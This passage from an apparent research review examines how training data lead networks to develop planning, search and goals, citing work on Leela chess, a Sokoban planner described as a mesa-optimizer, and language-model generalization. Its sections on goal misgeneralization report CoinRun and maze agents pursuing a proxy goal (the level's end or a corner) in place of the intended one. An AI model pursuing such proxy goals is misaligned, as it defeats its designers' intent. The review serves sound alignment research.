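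The training targets don't explain these errors. Leela learns to predict the share of visits each move gets from a search program that explores possible lines of play. When the researchers ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average. Training on these positions would have favored the correct move, but such positions probably never occurred in training. A preference for safe moves is useful in most games, and the final layer improved Leela's play on the puzzles it solved.

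### Does training on search results cause look-ahead?

Leela's training data could favor look-ahead because they contain a huge variety of positions and the targets come from search. According to Jenner and colleagues, the network they studied learned from search results that an earlier model had produced. To match these results in a complicated position, the network has to predict the outcome of a search without access to the search itself, and short-sighted rules would often predict it incorrectly.

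This explanation is plausible, but none of the three Leela studies tested it by training a similar network on fewer positions or on targets made without search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2021) examined the uses of search separately in systems with a built-in planner. Planning helped most during training, by computing targets and generating data, but wasn't enough on its own for strong generalization to changed environments. These results show that search can produce useful training targets and data, but not that a network trained on them will look ahead internally.

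Targets from search aren't necessary for planning, though. The Sokoban networks learned to plan from rewards alone.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earn. They gave it no simulator and no planning procedure. The network's memory is a stack of grids with the same layout as the board. Before each action, the network runs its three layers three times, and it carries its memory over to the next action.

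After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels from the same source. On harder levels, it solved about 5% more when the researchers made it wait several steps before its first move. Guez and colleagues regard such behavior as a sign of planning, but they didn't look for plans inside the network.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find plans inside a game-playing network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which direction a box would next leave it, and another predicted which direction the player would next enter it from. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that was blocked.

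To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then altered its activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they did this in the third layer, the network pushed the box along the long route in 81% of cases, compared with 4% for random alterations of similar size. For the player's routes, the figures were 99% and 28%.

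In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same design and could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Early in a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its score by 0.1 points. During these circles, the plan's accuracy improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments without a circle. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of these circles, which suggests that it walks in circles to gain time for planning.

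The researchers then retrained the network with the option to wait in place for a smaller penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network waited instead of walking, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly the same. This experiment varied one part of training, the reward, which changed how the network gained time to plan but not whether it planned.

### How the network builds and changes a plan

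In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's plan directly from its memory. The memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers, and 59 of them represent paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of solved levels by 58%, whereas erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, to match the number of other channels, still reduced it by 41%.

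Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 5 of the same row, so the box has to leave columns 2, 3 and 4 to the right. The network builds and corrects the route as follows:

1. The image of the board activates "right" at the box, in column 2, and next to the target, in column 4.
2. Learned weights extend the path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two pieces meet in column 3. Other, weaker weights let a path turn a corner.
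3. If there is a wall in the way, it produces negative values. The same weights pass these values back along the path and erase it from the blocked end, so another path can take over.
4. If a square has two competing directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both directions stayed active.

The weights that extend a path encode how a push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game, although training rewarded it only for solving levels. When the researchers strengthened these weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board after training only on 10 × 10 boards. They also found similar mechanisms in four networks trained from other random starting points.

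Researchers disagree about whether this is search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. The 2025 study calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself runs an optimization process. The network's mechanism meets the definition of learned search, because it works out where pushes lead and abandons blocked routes before the network acts. But it compares routes only crudely. A path's activity doesn't reflect its length, and the network usually chooses a short path because the path's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

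### What made the Sokoban network plan?

The main training set contains 900,000 randomly generated Sokoban levels, so storing a solution for each would be difficult. Guez and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000, their larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while a smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. With 1,000, the networks did worse even on the training levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a larger set helps the network discover solutions because it provides a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones.

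Of these studies, Guez and colleagues' came closest to testing whether varied levels lead to planning. But they measured only how many levels the networks solved, and a network might solve new levels with rules of thumb. The later studies used probes that could detect plans inside networks, but they examined networks trained on the full set of levels. Applying those probes to networks trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels would show whether plans appear only when the levels are varied enough. Bush and colleagues leave the role of training factors, including the network's design and the game's rules, to future work.

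The network's design matters. With the same kind of levels, a network whose memory didn't follow the layout of the board solved only 74% of new levels. But a memory that lasts from one action to the next isn't essential, because both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found evidence of plans in a network without one.

Bush and colleagues' probes also read the network's plans more accurately as training went on. They saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read a plan from a saved network, the more that network gained from extra computing time. This result doesn't identify what in the training data produced the plans.

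### The argument that varied tasks favor optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network can be the result of optimization without optimizing anything itself.

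Their main argument compares two ways to get good behavior. Training can prepare a policy for each case in advance, or it can build a network that works out what to do when a case arises. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one route out of eight takes three bits. The total that goes into each case is

(P − f(x))/N + x

where P is the number of bits that training supplies, N is the number of different cases, and x is the number of bits the network supplies itself each time it runs. Building a network that can do this costs f(x) bits of training, and the rest is divided among the N cases. As N grows, each case gets a smaller share of the training, but the network can apply all of x to whichever case it faces.

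With invented numbers, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². The best choice of x then depends on the number of cases:

| Cases N | Best x | Prepared by training, per case | Total per case | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The network's own search adds almost nothing with two cases, but with 200 it doubles the total and is worth devoting all of the training to.

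A second argument is based on simplicity. Listing every turn through a long maze takes many bits, whereas a general procedure for solving mazes can be short. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce such a procedure even from a single maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expect optimizers to be more likely when a task involves predicting people, because people themselves optimize.

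The formula assumes that each case needs a completely different policy. Many tasks don't, such as modular addition and linear regression, where one fixed calculation can cover every case. Variety makes it harder to store each case separately, but it doesn't by itself favor search over other general rules. Search should have an advantage when no simple rule covers the cases. Sokoban is a good candidate because it is PSPACE-complete, which means that a fast method for every level would also give a fast method for a very large class of other hard problems.

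### Why training might produce rules of thumb instead

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to doubt their conclusion. The first is that a network has to repeat its search every time it runs, while training has to find a good rule of thumb only once. They note that developers spent far more computation on training most networks than on running them, which favors working out rules of thumb in advance. A penalty on running time would favor this even more.

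A network with a fixed number of layers can also perform only a limited number of computation steps, as the networks trained on graph connectivity showed. Leela seems to approach its limit at the seventh move. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to ease this limit by letting a network store intermediate results. The Sokoban network stores its unfinished plan from one action to the next, so waiting or walking in circles gives it more computation steps.

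Another obstacle is that gradient descent changes a network gradually, and part of a search procedure may be useless without the rest. The same problem delays induction heads, which need two parts to work together. The Sokoban mechanism may be easier to learn because even an incomplete version is useful. A path that extends by one square can already help with a box next to its target. This is a guess, since none of the Sokoban studies traced how individual weights developed.

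Finally, simple rules may be sufficient, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of tic-tac-toe, where they are enough for perfect play. A network can also use both rules and search. In chess, Leela combines look-ahead with a learned preference for safe moves, and either can determine the output. A single score for how much a task favors search, like the one in the formula, doesn't capture this mixture.

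Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. If the Sokoban network counts as a mesa-optimizer, mesa-optimization can arise in simpler systems than they expected. The network's design dates from 2019, and the version that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed has only 1.29 million weights.

### Which goal does an agent learn?

Even if training produces an agent that seems to pursue a goal, that goal may not be the one its designers intended. The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced. The player starts at the left end of each level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward.

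In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the right end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. In training, getting the coin and going right had led to the same reward. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

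The number of coins collected can hide this failure, because a coin may lie in the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end still collected the coin in 59% of levels where it was placed randomly. The paper notes that the agent's advantage of 3.6 percentage points over the baseline could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental collection by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

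They then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further. A small share is probably enough because both strategies earn the same reward in the other 98%, so only the levels with random placement reward one strategy more than the other. Examples that the shortcut got wrong also helped the network learn the true procedure in the graph experiments.

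An agent can learn to find coins anywhere in a level even when the training coins appear in only a small part of it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got this result by spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. An agent in a maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. As they placed the training cheese within a larger area around the corner, the agent improved, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

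The CoinRun levels already varied in other ways, since a program generated a new arrangement of obstacles for each. That variety helped the agent's skills generalize to new obstacles but didn't teach it to look for the coin. Varying the coin's position, by contrast, affected which goal the agent seemed to have.

An agent can learn a wrong goal even if that goal doesn't perfectly match the reward in training. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

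### How can researchers measure goal-directedness?

A failed agent may have the wrong goal or may simply be incompetent. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's trajectory, the series of positions it passes through. The "agent" explanation assumes that it is trying to maximize some reward, and the "device" explanation assumes that it follows some fixed policy without regard to reward. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over all the rewards or policies under consideration:

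p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here τ is the trajectory, R is a possible reward, d is a possible policy, and η is the probability assigned to each reward or policy before seeing the trajectory. By definition, goal misgeneralization requires that the reward is low in the new environment and that the trajectory is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

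The researchers tested this in a small grid world, where the possible goals were simply its accessible squares. The table shows −log p for each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit:

| Behavior | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
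| Gets stuck from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Reaches the goal from any starting point | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The agent that went to the old position missed its intended goal but still counted as goal-directed. Its trajectory was e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent explanation. The agent that got stuck did not count as goal-directed.

The method requires a list of possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow. It also measures only behavior, so a lookup table with the right step for every square would get the same score as a network that plans a route. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behavior appears to serve from an objective that the system represents and uses internally. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments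 don't show mesa-optimization.

An agent's behavior may not point to a single goal. The CoinRun agent's network had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the right end, where the coin had always been in training. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from the place with the highest estimate.

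Researchers have had more success changing the Sokoban network's route than changing its goal. The 2024 study trained one probe to read the direction of the next box movements and another to read which target the network would fill next. Altering the activity that the first probe reads changed the network's action as intended in 49% of cases, compared with only 5% for the second. The board always shows the targets, so the network may not need to store its choice of target separately from the route.

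In the 2025 study of the Sokoban network, training deducted points for every step, but the numbers that represent a path inside the network don't depend on the path's length. The study calls this mismatch benign because the network still usually finds the shorter path. The mismatch is direct evidence that a network's internal values can differ from its reward even when it behaves well.

Leela's goal is harder to identify. It was trained to match the results of a search, so it may look ahead only to predict which move that search would choose. It has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

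## Do the same patterns hold in language models?

The same patterns partly hold in language models. Like small networks, they generalize better when their training data combine the same facts in many ways, cover varied situations and include many kinds of problems. But the benefit usually grows gradually, without a sharp threshold like the one in linear regression. Even for simple sums, a language model may rely on many small rules instead of one general algorithm.

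Language models are also harder to study. Text doesn't come divided into countable tasks. A model is trained on most of its text only about once, whereas a network that groks modular addition is trained on the same data thousands of times. A single language model also both memorizes and generalizes. For example, it may recall the height of Mount Everest but calculate (7 − 4) × 7. Language models now solve open mathematical problems, so they can clearly go beyond their training text, but it is much less clear which data produced which ability.

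### Combining two facts

Two-step reasoning is a useful intermediate case between toy tasks and language. A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the step in between. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts of this kind. Each of the 2,000 entities had 20 basic facts linking it to other entities. The training data also included some of the two-step facts that follow from the basic ones, and the main variable was the ratio of two-step to basic facts.

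A small family tree shows how the ratio works. Suppose Carl is the son of Bo and Ana, and Eva and Finn are the children of Carl and Dora. Listing everyone's known parents takes six basic facts, such as "Eva's father is Carl". These give only four two-step facts, which name Carl's parents as grandparents of Eva and Finn. Listing each married person's husband or wife adds four basic facts, for a total of ten, and raises the number of two-step facts to 16, including circular ones such as "Dora's husband's wife is Dora".

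According to Wang and colleagues, a higher ratio favors the general circuit because that circuit has less to store. A memorizing circuit stores every basic fact and every two-step fact. The general circuit stores each basic fact once, plus a second copy if the fact also serves as a second step. If training includes all the two-step facts in the family tree, the numbers are:

| | Parents only | Parents and marriages |
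|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 6 | 10 |
| Two-step facts | 4 | 16 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Facts stored by memorizing | 10 | 26 |
| Facts stored by the general circuit | 8 | 16 |

The general circuit needs at most two copies of each basic fact, so its advantage over memorization grows with the ratio of inferred facts to basic facts. The same efficiency argument applies to modular addition.

The results fit the argument. At a ratio of 7.2, the transformer had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps but could answer at most 9.2% of new two-step questions. It took about 50 times as many steps to answer almost all of them correctly. At a ratio of 18, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues kept the ratio at 9 and varied the size of the dataset by changing the number of entities, the transformer needed about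 the same number of passes through the data to learn to answer new questions. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size.

However, their experiment doesn't separate the ratio from coverage. On average, each basic fact could be followed by 19 others, so training included about 95% of all possible combinations at a ratio of 18 and 38% at 7.2. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the ratio to real-world facts and raises it by adding training data. The paper puts the threshold for similar transformers at about 3.6 for slow generalization and up to 18 for fast generalization.

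### Facts that training never combines

Wang and colleagues also set aside 5% of the basic facts, which appeared in training only on their own. Even after 2 million training steps, the transformer could not combine two of these facts. In the circuit, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass its result, such as "Michelle", to the upper layers, which look up the second fact. The transformer fails because nothing in training causes the upper layers to store a copy of a fact that never serves as a second step.

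When the task was to compare two entities, for example by age, the transformer did generalize to facts it had never compared in training. It looked up both facts in the same lower layers, so it needed to store each fact only once.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a transformer to perfectly combine facts it had never seen combined by changing only the training data. They showed it every basic fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position that a second step normally occupies.

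The method failed when the researchers used the placeholder format only for the set-aside facts, and also when they removed all two-step examples from training. The transformer apparently has to learn the rule from some facts and see the other facts in the same format. It generalized only partly when only some of the set-aside facts appeared in this format.

Their main experiments used 200 entities and 20 relations, and each entity had a fact for every relation. In a larger set of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each entity had facts for only a tenth of the relations. The transformer learned to combine set-aside facts much sooner with the smaller, denser set, and had not finished learning with the larger one when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto attribute the difference to density. But the transformer also went through the smaller set many more times, because both runs had the same number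 of steps and the larger set had ten times as many basic facts. Wang and colleagues' finding about passes through the data suggests that these extra passes could account for much of the difference.

Ordinary language models seem to have a similar difficulty with the second step. Venuto and Venuto cite an experiment in which Biran and colleagues took activity from a later layer of a language model and inserted it into an earlier one. The model then correctly answered up to 66% of the two-step questions it had previously answered wrongly. It had probably failed on these questions because it found the result of the first step too late to look up the second.

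### Short and long action sequences

Planning problems also require several steps, and the mix of short and long training examples can matter more than the longest ones. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion weights on 13 planning domains, including Blocksworld, in which a gripper stacks and unstacks blocks. The model read a starting situation and a series of actions, then had to list every action that was possible next. This meant applying the rules that any plan must follow, but the model didn't have to produce a plan.

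Long and colleagues trained one version on sequences of two, four and six actions and another only on sequences of six. They then tested both on all three lengths and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. The table shows average accuracy in nine of the domains:

| Domain | Trained on 2, 4 and 6 actions | Trained on 6 actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 99.7% | 35.9% |
| Satellite | 95.9% | 55.3% |
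| VisitAll | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| Blocksworld | 77.0% | 35.2% |
| Depots | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| Rovers | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Logistics | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| ALFWorld | 0.06% | 0% |
| FloorTile | 0% | 0.11% |

Mixed training did better in ten of the 13 domains and used 1% to 6% fewer training tokens in every domain. One of the ten is ALFWorld, where both versions failed almost completely, so the benefit is clear in only nine.

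Much of the benefit probably comes from familiarity with the test lengths, since the second version had never trained on two or four actions. In an artificial world with sequences of up to 16 actions, mixed training raised accuracy by 59 percentage points for single actions but by only 0.3 points for sequences of 16, so adding short sequences at least didn't make the model worse at long ones. With models of 3 to 8 billion weights and an easier test, mixed training improved accuracy on the longest sequences in 16 of 19 comparisons and hardly changed it in the others. Huang and colleagues' staged training on proofs also kept easier problems in every stage.

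The same study shows that two kinds of variety can have opposite effects. Increasing the number of different source examples from 50 to 1,600, without training for longer, raised accuracy in artificial worlds from 39.0% to 61.8%. Increasing the number of action types from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 65.1%. The model's accuracy at predicting the results of the original five actions also fell, from 98.7% to 47.7% on identical questions.

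This is compatible with the results from small networks. New situations provide more evidence about the same rules, whereas new action types add rules that the model has to learn from the same number of examples. Adding classes had a similar effect on the networks that generated three-dimensional shapes.

### How much can a language model store?

If lack of memory can force a network to generalize, a language model's capacity should affect whether it generalizes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small transformers on strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorize. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a 64-token string contained 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the amount the models stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights can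 store about 5,100 of these strings.

Doubling the precision of the weights raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The measured capacity also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* repeated the experiment with random labels and its own transformers and found about 0.78 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits.

To separate memorization of ordinary text from general knowledge of language, the researchers compared the model under study with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model can compress a passage to 200 bits and the model under study can compress it to 150, the model under study has memorized 50 bits about that passage, because general knowledge of language accounts for the rest of the compression.

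On web text without duplicates, the models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached their capacity. With still larger datasets, they memorized less and began to do better on new text. Morris and colleagues mention the possible explanation that a model at capacity has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalize.

This fits the memory explanation for task diversity, but it doesn't show that memory is always the cause. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer switched to reading labels from its input long before its memory was full. Morris and colleagues also trained their models on small datasets many times over, so the models' memory could fill up. A large language model is usually trained on a passage too few times to store all of it, even if it has room.

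At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it can hold, so it can't have stored more than a small part of that text. We can't tell from this which parts it stored or which rules it learned from the rest.

### Does generalization come late in pretraining?

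In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They took ten versions saved during pretraining (the main stage of training on text) and trained each a little more to follow instructions. They then compared the model's loss on its training text with its scores on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and scientific knowledge.

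Scores often rose well after the loss on related training text had settled at a low value. There was no single jump, and the delay varied between groups of data. The delay was longer for text that took longer to fit. Mathematics and code scores improved only after the model had fitted many more passages than it needed for the other two subjects.

The delay coincided with a change in how the model processed text. OLMoE is a mixture of experts: each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss had settled, the model increasingly routed related passages through the same experts. The similarity in routing had a correlation of 0.93 or more with test scores in all four subjects, whereas training loss did not reliably track the scores.

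Li and colleagues show that a language model can keep improving while its training loss stays flat, but not that it first memorized answers and then replaced them with a rule, as the word "grokking" implies. They count a passage as memorized once its loss stays low, but the loss can become low before the model has seen the passage, in which case the model has already generalized in some sense. Their correlations also come from at most ten saved versions of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

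### Which documents help a model reason?

Tracing an answer back to the training documents is another way to find out whether a model recalls or computes it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they chose 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the model's answers. A document's influence is roughly how much the answer's log probability would have changed if the document had counted for more in training.

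For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though answers to many of the individual steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. One task was to calculate the slope of a line through two points. For all 20 of these questions with the larger model, and 16 with the smaller one, the top 100 documents included formulas or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. Code was much more common among influential documents than in the training data overall.

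This matches what happens in small networks. All slope questions share a formula, so training on one helps the model answer the others, as in linear regression. The year a particular library opened doesn't follow from a rule like this, so the model has to memorize it.

Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the mathematical answers. They consider this unlikely, because the answers that were in the sample had little influence. The method is also an approximation that leaves out later fine-tuning and changes to the attention layers. They checked it on a smaller scale by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing random documents did.

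### Arithmetic with many small rules

A model that doesn't look up an answer may still lack a general algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step. They found that the models used many separate neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward layers), each following a simple rule, rather than a stored table of answers or a single procedure like column subtraction. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range.

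Several rough rules can together give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, a second does the same for answers from 130 to 165, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three. But if one neuron responds wrongly, the model may give a different answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of a language model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns. These patterns already explained most of the model's accuracy early in training and then gradually approached their final form, without the late switch seen in modular addition.

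Later work shows that the rules generalize across formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The model therefore had the neurons it needed but hadn't activated them correctly. Both studies used only numbers that the model reads as a single token, up to about 1,000, so they don't show how models handle longer ones.

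Researchers still disagree about how to describe the mechanism. Naganna and colleagues list rival accounts in which language models represent numbers geometrically or combine a rough estimate with a separate calculation of exact digits. Models may also use more than one method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula that predicts how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. The formula worked for two models but failed for Gemini Pro, perhaps because that model uses different methods for different lengths. It worked for all three when the researchers told them to add digit by digit and write out each step.

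None of these studies compared models trained on different text, so we don't know what in the data makes a model learn many small rules instead of one algorithm.

### More kinds of training environments

Reinforcement learning experiments on language models are closer to the toy experiments, because researchers can count the kinds of problems they use. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments, which are programs that set problems and check the answers. Each covers one kind of problem, such as sorting, Sudoku or integration. They set 50 environments aside for testing and trained language models on up to 256 of the others. Models trained on more environments did better on the 50 they had never seen.

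Each environment adjusted its difficulty to the model. When the model solved at least 90% of the hardest current problems, the environment added a harder level, and it eventually dropped the easiest ones. This kept most problems solvable but not trivial, which also worked best in the graph experiments. Training on all 400 environments improved a model with 1.5 billion weights by 3.37 percentage points on six other tests. Continuing its original training improved it by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. Both the number of environments and the adjustable difficulty differed from the original training, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

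Adding training environments brings diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models to use software tools in up to 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% without this training to 38.5%, but the gains shrank after 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found diminishing returns much earlier, between 75 and 85 environments, possibly because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), concludes that adding environments soon stops helping unless they are diverse.

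Combining environments can partly replace adding new ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins two environments when the output of one can serve as the input of the other. For example, a model might have to sort a list and then use the sorted list in a second problem. Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. More combinations of the same facts also helped the network learn the general rule in two-step reasoning.

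The gains in these studies are gradual, with no clear equivalent of the task-diversity threshold. Individual skills could still have thresholds, because an average over many skills can rise smoothly even if each one appears suddenly. Better scores also don't show that a model has learned a new algorithm, since it may have learned to check its work or take longer before answering.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) offers a cleaner test of whether a skill transfers. It trained language models to answer questions by searching for information about a fictional world, then tested them in new worlds that shared no facts with the first. The models did about as well in a new world of the same size and in one ten times as large, so they hadn't just memorized facts. Qwen models also made more searches when a question required more steps. A Llama model did this only up to a point, so the same training data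 produced a less general skill in that model.

Transfer to longer tasks also varies between models. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained three models on tasks with at most 14 uses of software tools. All three got better at combining environments that had never appeared together in training. On tasks that needed 16 to 28 tool uses, the models with 4 and 8 billion weights kept improving, but the one with 1.7 billion got worse late in training.

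The content of the problems and the type of reward can matter as much as the number of environments. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial programming problems from four environments improved mathematics scores more than training on 25,000 real contest problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the subject of the training prompts and the reward while keeping the number of prompts the same. Training on open-ended conversation, with a reward based on human preferences, also greatly improved reasoning and coding. Training on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning but helped much less with conversation.

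## Can the emergence of search or goals be forecast from the training data?

Nobody can yet forecast from the training data when a network will develop search or goals. Researchers can make such forecasts for a few simple circuits, and the induction head is the clearest success. A forecast of this kind needs four things:

- a measure of the diversity that matters, such as the number of Markov chains or the lookahead of graph problems
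- a list of the solutions the network could learn, including shortcuts
- a law that gives the threshold in numbers before the network has trained
- a test for the mechanism itself, because a good score can have other causes

A forecaster can easily overlook a solution that the network might learn. For example, someone who considered only memorizing and following links would not have predicted the link-counting shortcut that Ye and colleagues' transformers learned.

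### Induction heads, the best case

Aoyama and colleagues come close to meeting all four needs for induction heads. Their boundary, based on how often and how reliably words repeat, predicts whether the heads will form, and a test on repeated random text shows whether they have formed. The main alternative is for the network to rely on word-pair statistics stored in its weights.

They also fitted a law for when the heads form:

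number of updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 such sequences, they should need only 1,300 updates but 170 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

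This law doesn't include the content of the text. When the researchers changed the share of passages with repeated word pairs, the heads' strength changed, but they still started to form at about the same time. The data therefore affect whether the circuit forms, but the batch settings largely determine when it forms. The researchers also knew in advance which circuit to look for.

Linear regression is another favorable case, since a formula from Wurgaft and colleagues predicts when a network will return to memorizing. But researchers must first use earlier training runs to set the formula's three parameters.

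### Comparing the time to memorize with the time to generalize

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026), Song and Ye tried to predict the smallest network that memorizes its training data before it generalizes. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table modulo a prime. Their main comparison used ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random starting points for each prime and network size.

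For each size, they measured generalization time and memorization time separately. Generalization time is the number of passes through the data before the network reaches 99% accuracy on unseen divisions. Memorization time is the number of passes it needs to fit 99% of an equally large table of random answers, which it can only memorize. The network should grok if generalization takes longer than memorization, and generalize without a delay if it takes less time.

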